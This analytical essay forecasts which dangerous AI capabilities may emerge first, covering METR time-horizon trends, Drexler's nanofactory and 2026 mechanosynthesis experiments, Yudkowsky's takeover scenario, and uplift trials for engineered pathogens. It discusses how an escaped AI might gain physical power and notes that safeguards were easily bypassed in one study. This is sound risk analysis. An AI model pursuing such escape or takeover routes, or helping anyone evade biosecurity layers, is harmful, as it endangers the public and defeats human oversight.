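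Skill at AI research could speed up the growth of all capabilities at once. If they all grew twice as fast after the second year, science would cross its danger threshold after three years and persuasion after four, which halves the time between them. Some evidence suggests that this kind of acceleration has begun. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration a year later. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

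The model also assumes steady growth, but *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings that don't fit. Larger models can do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, longer reasoning can make answers less accurate, and performance can collapse as problems get harder.

A single score also can't fully describe a skill. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI errors as local and opaque, because a small change in wording or format can turn a success into a failure, and users find it hard to predict when this will happen. Such errors matter most in long plans. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step plan only 36% of the time, if the errors were independent and it could not correct them. Its average score could look dangerous long before it was reliable enough to carry out an attack.

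Small errors in the inputs can also change the order. If science grew by 13 points a year instead of 20, it would cross its threshold just after persuasion. Forecasters can rarely estimate a skill's growth rate to within a third, and they know much less about where the thresholds are.

### Mathematics and software in 2025 and 2026

AI has improved at mathematics about as quickly as Wei's law suggests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems across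 all the tiers, as described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). But errors on that scale could not account for most of the rise.

The best-known measure for software is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR put GPT-4, from 2023, at about four minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at around three and a half hours, though it later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in early 2026, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

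That last figure reflects a limit of the test, because when a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". In May METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks is also expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

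The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who uses time horizons to estimate *r* in the threshold model could mistake this unevenness for a change in the rate of progress.

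The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would shift a forecast by about five months if the doubling time is four months. METR may also have used stronger human testers on harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time.

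### Real research tasks

OpenAI also tracks how its agents perform on tasks from its own researchers. Its first *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in September, found that success rates had generally risen from January to July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The November report estimated that from March to October, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

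Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested.

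This breakdown does not fit Wei's law well. Code is supposed to be easy to check, yet one kind of coding had the lowest success rate. Perhaps such code has to run fast inside a large existing system, so passing a short test proves little. If so, success depends on how well the available check matches the real job, which can vary widely between tasks in the same field.

The figures have weaknesses. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many of the tasks that were hardest to check. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved.

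Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that convert a model's general benchmark score into a METR-style horizon give lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Part of this gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who already knows the system might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold correction would shrink the gap at OpenAI to a factor of about three. Naam is more convincing on the trend. If real-world horizons are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons, as he finds for June to October, then *r* is lower for messy work than for work that a program can score.

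METR has started to test such work directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports the result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. On either account, models are weaker at designing tests than at coding, but they may be catching up.

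Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since AI is already more persuasive than experts in typed conversation, this suggests a system may become very persuasive without being a good judge of arguments.

### Profiles across many skills

Research that measures a wider range of abilities gives less support to the idea that social skills lag. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Language and social cognition were among the strongest, while planning actions and simulating their results was among the weakest. The order was largely the same in every system, which suggests that it comes from something they share, such as training data or methods, rather than one company's choices.

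*Cognitive Dark Matter* seems to contradict this, because it puts social reasoning among the abilities that AI is likely to miss. Both papers could be right if AI does well on written tests of social cognition but is poor at manipulating real people. Such a test may only require working out what a character in a short story believes, whereas a manipulator has to deal with someone who reacts and may be hiding something.

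The weakness in planning may matter more for the order. A ten-minute conversation requires little planning, but gaining influence over an official may require months of it, with each step depending on how the last one went. A socially skilled AI that plans poorly would do well on the kind of persuasion that researchers can score quickly. When it crossed the danger threshold for persuasion might then depend more on improvements in its planning than on further gains in social skill. Developers are already working hard on planning because long software projects also need it.

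## Molecular nanotechnology and the limits on inventing it by thought

Laboratory experiments are slow, so physical science is unlikely to be the first way an AI becomes dangerous unless the AI can avoid most of them. Writers on AI risk have debated this mainly for molecular nanotechnology. These proposed machines would build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely, and some could copy themselves. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could invent such machines largely by thinking. His critics think it would need years of laboratory work, during which people could notice and intervene.

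### Drexler's nanofactory

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes Drexler's own summary of the design, a factory small enough to stand on a desk. Its smallest devices would bring reactive molecules together at chosen points so that bonds form only there, a process called mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would carry the resulting parts to bigger devices, which would join them into bigger parts, until the factory had made a product large enough to hold, which could be another factory.

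In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead control where molecules are, preventing unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules involved apart. He calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

Small machines can also be very productive for their weight. An arm a millionth as long has a millionth as far to move, so at the same speed it makes a million times as many movements per second. But one device alone would build very little. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and a device placing a million atoms a second would take 19 billion years to place them all. Doing it in a day would take about seven trillion devices. If the devices could build copies of themselves, one would become seven trillion after about 43 doublings. The technology matters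 to arguments about AI takeover because whoever had the first working system might soon have an entire industry.

### The debate with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In 2001 Smalley argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space available and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that none of his designs used fingers. The ribosomes in living cells build proteins without them, and the atoms in a reacting molecule stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours.

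Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he argued, and biology has never produced a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. He thought a machine that worked in a vacuum would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that if a reaction gave the wrong result, a designer could choose different conditions or a different product. In the last letter of the exchange, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few combinations to work reliably.

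Neither man was discussing AI. Smalley claimed that nobody could build the machines, and Drexler claimed that people could, through a long engineering project in which each generation of tools would help build the next. Drexler also quoted Smalley's remark that when scientists say something is possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take.

### What experiments had achieved by 2026

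Recent experiments settle a small part of the argument. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used mechanical motion to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface, in a vacuum close to absolute zero. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. They also built two four-atom chains side by side, which took four transfers with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four without an error.

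Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon and had much less control. One tool deposited carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, and often removed a silicon atom instead. The team got the intended outcome only about 40–60% of the time with simple movements, so it could rarely plan more than five steps. A redesigned tool then removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, which let the team remove about ten atoms in sequence.

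Smalley's warning was therefore accurate for the first tool on bare silicon, but too pessimistic for the redesigned tool and the surface that Cowie's team prepared. At least a few reactions belong on his list, and they work without water or enzymes. Both preprints come from one company, CBN Nano Technologies, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

A nanofactory is still a very long way off, since a useful product would need at least hundreds of millions of atoms. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is about 0.1%. Even 163 successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. Blue and colleagues could remove some stray atoms, which they call a preliminary form of error correction, but a factory would have to find and repair its mistakes automatically and extremely fast.

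### Yudkowsky's scenario

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that designs simple molecular machinery and pays or persuades people to carry out the first physical step without knowing what it is for. The first machines build better ones, until the AI no longer needs human industry for power and computers.

Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He chose nanotechnology because *Nanosystems* had already analysed what physics seems to allow, and he expects a much smarter mind to find something better. A flaw in one detail therefore doesn't refute his general claim. But a lower bound has to be achievable, and his argument works only if it is achievable quickly. If the machinery required ten years of experiments, the scenario would show how powerful an AI might eventually become, but not that it could act before anyone could respond.

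The plan needs a little persuasion as well as science, so an AI that excelled at chemistry but was very bad at persuading people might fail at the first physical step, unless its developers had already given it a laboratory.

### Why thought may not be enough

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that an AI can learn from much less data than people need, but still needs some. Engineers can often design a circuit board that works the first time because they build it from chips whose behaviour they already know. Nobody has a catalogue of well-tested parts for nanomachines. An AI would have to find out how the parts behave, build prototypes and learn in detail why they failed, and it would need excellent laboratories to do so.

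People run those laboratories today. The essay concludes that they could delay the technology by years if they wanted to, and use the time to study and improve the AI. It acknowledges that there are probably much easier ways for the AI to kill everyone in the meantime, but notes that most of them would leave the AI with nobody to supply its chips and power.

Many of the experiments would have to happen in sequence, because they would depend on the products or results of earlier ones. Early machines would probably need unusually pure materials and break down often, so engineers might have to build several generations of them before they had anything useful. Checking the work is slow too, since instruments that can image single atoms are extremely sensitive to vibration.

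In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, reviewed the research on building diamond-like structures by mechanosynthesis and doubted that even a very capable AI could develop the technology quickly. Titotal is not a specialist in the field but drew on advice from Philip Moriarty, a physicist with experience of the experiments. Titotal later stressed that the conclusion applied to one proposed weapon, not to AI risk as a whole. The review predates the experiments of 2026, so its account of the state of the art is out of date.

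Other critics point to how long large projects take. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to full production, and a new chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build. These examples are only weak evidence about AI, because much of that time went to design work, negotiation and waiting for decisions, which an AI might speed up. A better measure would be how long the same projects would have taken if all the thinking had been instantaneous.

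In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker. Extra intelligence may achieve little if something else is in short supply. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

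Some of the disagreement may reflect people's training. In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), José Luis Ricón observes that mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists tend to assume that anything physics doesn't forbid is achievable with enough knowledge. Engineers suspect that physics may forbid more than anyone can prove, and Ricón sides with them. For example, there is a theoretical limit on how much computation a volume of matter can do, but heat and material problems may keep real computers far below it. Ricón admits that he hasn't read *Nanosystems*, so his scepticism is about new technology in general and not about Drexler's calculations.

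### The bottleneck formula

A short formula shows how much these limits matter. Let *e* be the share of a project's time that cannot be accelerated, and let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose that people would need 30 years to develop molecular nanotechnology and that AI does all the thinking 1,000 times faster:

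| Share that cannot be accelerated (*e*) | Overall speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 15 years |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 3 years |
| 0.01 | 91 times | 4 months |
| 0.001 | 500 times | 3 weeks |
| 0 | 1,000 times | 11 days |

Once an AI thinks fast enough, thinking faster saves little time. If *e* is 0.1, an AI that thinks a million times faster than people would finish only ten days before one that thinks a thousand times faster. Disagreements about how intelligent an AI could become therefore matter less here than disagreements about *e*.

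Amodei's prediction for biology corresponds to an *e* of about 0.1. For 30 years of work to take three days, as it might in the fastest takeover scenarios, *e* would have to be below 0.0003, because all the waiting would have to fit into those three days. An intermediate value such as 0.01 would still be alarming, because the same work would take about four months and governments rarely respond to anything that quickly.

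The value of *e* for human researchers is only a starting point, because an AI might plan the work differently. Suppose 12 of the 30 years are spent on 120 experiments, run one after another and taking about five weeks each. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take 12 years. If better simulation also made nine in ten of the experiments unnecessary, it would take a little under 15 months. Extra laboratories would shorten this further only if some of the remaining 12 experiments didn't depend on each other's results.

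### Simulation and AlphaFold

Simulation is the most obvious way for an AI to reduce the number of experiments. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms, but nobody can use them to compute the behaviour of a large machine exactly. *Making Nanobots* describes a complete simulation of a complex nanomachine as extremely unlikely.

According to several replies to *Making Nanobots*, an AI wouldn't need an exact simulation. Approximate methods already give fairly accurate results for molecules with a small fraction of the computation, and an AI might discover better ones. It could check a fast method against a slower, more accurate one, or against published measurements. It could also simulate each basic part in detail once and then treat it as a simple block, just as a circuit designer doesn't recalculate the physics of every transistor. Finally, it could choose designs with enough margin to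 tolerate errors.

These are good reasons to expect fewer experiments, but the first parts would still need testing. In their 2026 work, Blue and colleagues found that two competing bonds in their first tool had almost the same calculated strength, so they could not reliably predict which would break. But they correctly reasoned that a redesigned tool would favour removing silicon, and that single design change saved them much trial and error. An AI that reasoned better might have skipped the first tool, but someone would still have had to test the second.

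Computing power is also a problem. An AI that had just escaped from its developers might have only modest hardware. It could need far more hardware to simulate the machines, but those machines might be its best way of getting it.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view often cite AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists tried for decades to predict the shape from the order of the links. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. One reply to *Making Nanobots* says that in 2008 people claimed even a superintelligence couldn't solve this problem. It also argues that an inventor has an easier task than predicting the shapes of natural proteins, because an inventor can choose the few designs whose behaviour is easiest to predict.

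AlphaFold shows that confident claims about what AI can never compute have a poor record. But it replaced many experiments by learning from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratory scientists had worked out over roughly half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for nanomachines, so an AI would have to gather much of the data itself. AlphaFold also marks some of its predictions as unreliable, and small uncertainties can add up when a design depends on many predictions.

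An AI could avoid having to invent a self-copying machine by starting from living cells, which already copy themselves and build complex molecules. *Making Nanobots* argues, however, that living cells cannot run an AI's software or replace its computers, and that making them communicate well enough to do so would be a huge research project. Some critics add that cells already use close to the minimum energy that physics allows for copying and arranging molecules, so artificial machines could not be much more efficient, though they could still be stronger or make materials that cells cannot.

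### AI-run laboratories

Results from automated laboratories bear on *e*, and most come from biology. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub had a team of AI agents design 92 small antibody fragments against variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. People then made and tested the designs, and two of the fragments bound better to recent variants. The same year, the company Chai Discovery reported that its model had designed antibodies for 52 targets. The company tested at most 20 designs per target and found at least one that worked for about half of the targets. Earlier methods usually required screening thousands or millions of candidates.

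In these projects AI shortened the search but did not make each round of testing faster. A laboratory that needs one round instead of five would spend 80% less time waiting. These were also fairly favourable cases, because biologists have standard ways to make a protein and measure whether it binds to a target.

AI has also begun to choose the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory through more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Robots ran many reactions at once, which helps when comparing many recipes. But the model needed the results of each round before it could plan the next, so the speed of the reactions and the robots limited its progress.

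None of this shows that *e* is close to 0.01 for a whole research programme. The projects lasted weeks or months, and each improved one step of a longer process. A new medicine still needs years of trials in patients, though an AI building a weapon could ignore safety rules and would only need to know whether the weapon worked.

*Making Nanobots* lists more automated factories and better robots among the developments that could weaken its argument, and the biology results suggest this has begun. But *e* is probably falling faster in biology than in nanotechnology. A biologist can order standard materials and use equipment found in thousands of laboratories, while the 2026 nanotechnology experiments needed specially made molecules and instruments that few laboratories have. An AI that excelled at physical science might therefore become dangerous through biology long before it could build a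 nanofactory.

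## Engineered pathogens and the measured help from AI

Many writers on AI risk expect engineered pathogens to become dangerous before nanotechnology does, because much less remains to be invented. A virus already copies itself, using the machinery of the cells it infects. If every infected person infected two others and nothing slowed the spread, about 33 rounds of infection would reach everyone on Earth. Immunity and changes in behaviour slow real epidemics, but an attacker would not have to build anything more after the release. Pathogens have also killed millions of people in past epidemics.

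An AI could help a person carry out such an attack or start one itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently begun a biological weapons project. Researchers have therefore concentrated on uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI help than a comparison group performs without it.

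Uplift also gives some idea of what an AI could do on its own initiative, because without laboratory robots it would have to work through human helpers. An AI that cannot guide a willing novice through an experiment would probably do no better with a hired novice who did not know its purpose. If the AI hired an expert instead, its ability to help experts would matter more.

### Novices, experts and new designs

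A novice trying to reproduce a known pathogen needs help with almost everything. But there are billions of novices, so AI could greatly increase the danger by giving each of them even a small chance of success. There are far fewer trained biologists, but each starts much closer to success, needs help only with the gaps in her knowledge, and can spot many of the AI's mistakes.

Designing a new pathogen is harder because it requires discoveries nobody has made. The result could be worse than a natural disease, since existing vaccines and immunity might not work against it.

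AI can already design some simple viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that AI had helped compose a complete, working genome for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and researchers could test each one in a dish. An attacker could not test how a new disease would spread through a human population without releasing it, so the need for experiments would still partly limit even an AI that designs genomes well.

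### The 2025 laboratory trial

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The tasks used only harmless material.

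The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out the procedures and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far too small to be statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. Both rates were much lower than anyone had expected:

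| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the team when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of finishing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so one or two lucky participants can greatly change the result.

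The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The team pooled the tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI reducing success by a quarter or more than doubling it, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. For the core sequence, the estimated factor was 1.32, again with an interval that included no effect.

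The trial left out several obstacles an attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the team had simplified some of the work. But they also had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, while a determined group might practise for years.

### Bad advice and later models

Many people took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one task that began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely at a computer.

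Among people in the AI group who had a workable plan, 41% succeeded, not the 21% implied by the original analysis. That analysis counted 56 people who appeared to have chosen correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested a serious problem in the lab work. But the notebooks showed that many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

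Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that mistaken AI advice may partly explain why AI helped so little, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a good plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. SecureBio publicly warns about AI-assisted biological attacks, so it would be useful for a group without that stake to repeat the analysis.

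Small gains can have a large combined effect when a project has several difficult steps. If better advice doubled the success rate on two of the three core tasks, and success on one did not affect the others, the share of novices completing all three would quadruple, from about 5% to about 20%. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit to novices working alone with mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out one from later models.

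No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. The main obstacle is time. METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The results came out six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released better models. Money is a smaller obstacle, since one leading written test in biology cost even more.

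### Written tests and laboratory success

AI does much better on written tests of expert knowledge. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for which virologists wrote questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Of the full test's 279 questions, 172 include images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

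*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025 the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on VCT, even on questions from their own specialities. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 0.56, compared with an expert average of 0.221, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

Virologists can know their field well and still score low on this test, because each question lists several statements and a person has to identify every correct one. An expert who judged each statement correctly 75% of the time would get only 24% of five-statement questions right. AI is scored the same way, so the comparison is fair, but this scoring can make a moderate advantage in knowledge look very large.

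Zhang and colleagues also tested uplift on written and computer-based biology problems, giving 57 novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that this was a rise from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, presumably because people ignored good advice or didn't ask for it.

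Zhang's and Hong's participants used models of about the same generation, so the difference between a factor of 4.16 and one of 1.4 is probably due more to the tasks than to the models.

One reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions, so the questions include the relevant facts and use the right technical terms. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used AI more did not do better at keeping cells alive. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool.

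Videos help with tacit skill, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks alone. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They think biosecurity experts rely too much on the difficulty of learning such diagnosis to keep people safe, when some dangerous work needs only the basic techniques. American universities alone award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related subjects each year.

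The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill. But about 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence. Basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine reliably within eight weeks.

The gap widens further because a person needs working instruments and may wait days for a result. Automated laboratories could remove some of the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments on DNA. People still had to build it, restock it and deal with some breakdowns. It did no work with living cells, and the researchers did not test whether it would help a novice do anything dangerous.

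AI is also weaker at deciding what to do next than at answering questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose what the laboratory had chosen. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. The scores may understate the agents' ability, since the laboratory's choice is not always the only good one.

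### Help for experts

Experts may gain more from AI than novices do if getting the best out of it takes expertise. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six biologists with doctorates, three of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using AI. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

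Anthropic treats this as its strongest single sign that a model might replace rare expertise. The result is suggestive, but with only six teams, one unusually good generalist could have changed the ranking. The graders also had to estimate the time saved, because no team did the exercise without AI. Nobody tested whether the plans would work.

Mythos 5 also performed better on average than three-quarters of 57 skilled people on a design problem with unpublished biological data. Anthropic regards this ability as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological threats.

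The expert reviewers also found serious weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas they considered new. It preferred complicated designs to simple ones, underestimated how errors build up over a long project, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack on paper, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Other tests of AI have found a similar weakness in planning, and these faults would matter even more to an AI working without an expert to correct it.

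### What the developers have concluded

AI companies use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the agent had reached that level.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarce knowledge is now the main limit on developing new weapons of this kind.

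In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can do that without reaching CB-2 by making a team of experts faster and more likely to succeed, even if it cannot replace the experts.

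Anthropic came to the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, this time "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also treats the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its transparency page.

These are the companies' judgements about their own products. Each company sets its thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides how to weigh the results. It has a commercial reason to find a model safe enough to sell, though exaggerating the danger can also make a product seem impressive. The judgement about CB-2 relies heavily on small groups of experts, whose opinions outsiders cannot easily check.

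Anthropic's CB-1 decisions can be reconciled with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices gained little. Anthropic applies the safeguards even though it admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1. It is also judging newer models than the trial tested, largely by the quality of their advice and plans. A laboratory trial of those models, with people who had studied some science, would test the CB-1 claim far more directly.

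### Defences and the danger threshold

The danger threshold for biology depends on several defences, including limits on access to AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, and vaccines. According to Hindustan Times, RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon, and recommends several layers. If an attack had to get past four independent layers that each stopped half of all attempts, one in 16 would succeed. The protection would be weaker if the same AI could help an attacker get past several layers.

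Limits on access to AI have a mixed record. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards. Anthropic has since added filters that restrict advanced biology in its general-access models and reserves the unrestricted versions for people it has vetted. But it concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's full biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the model.

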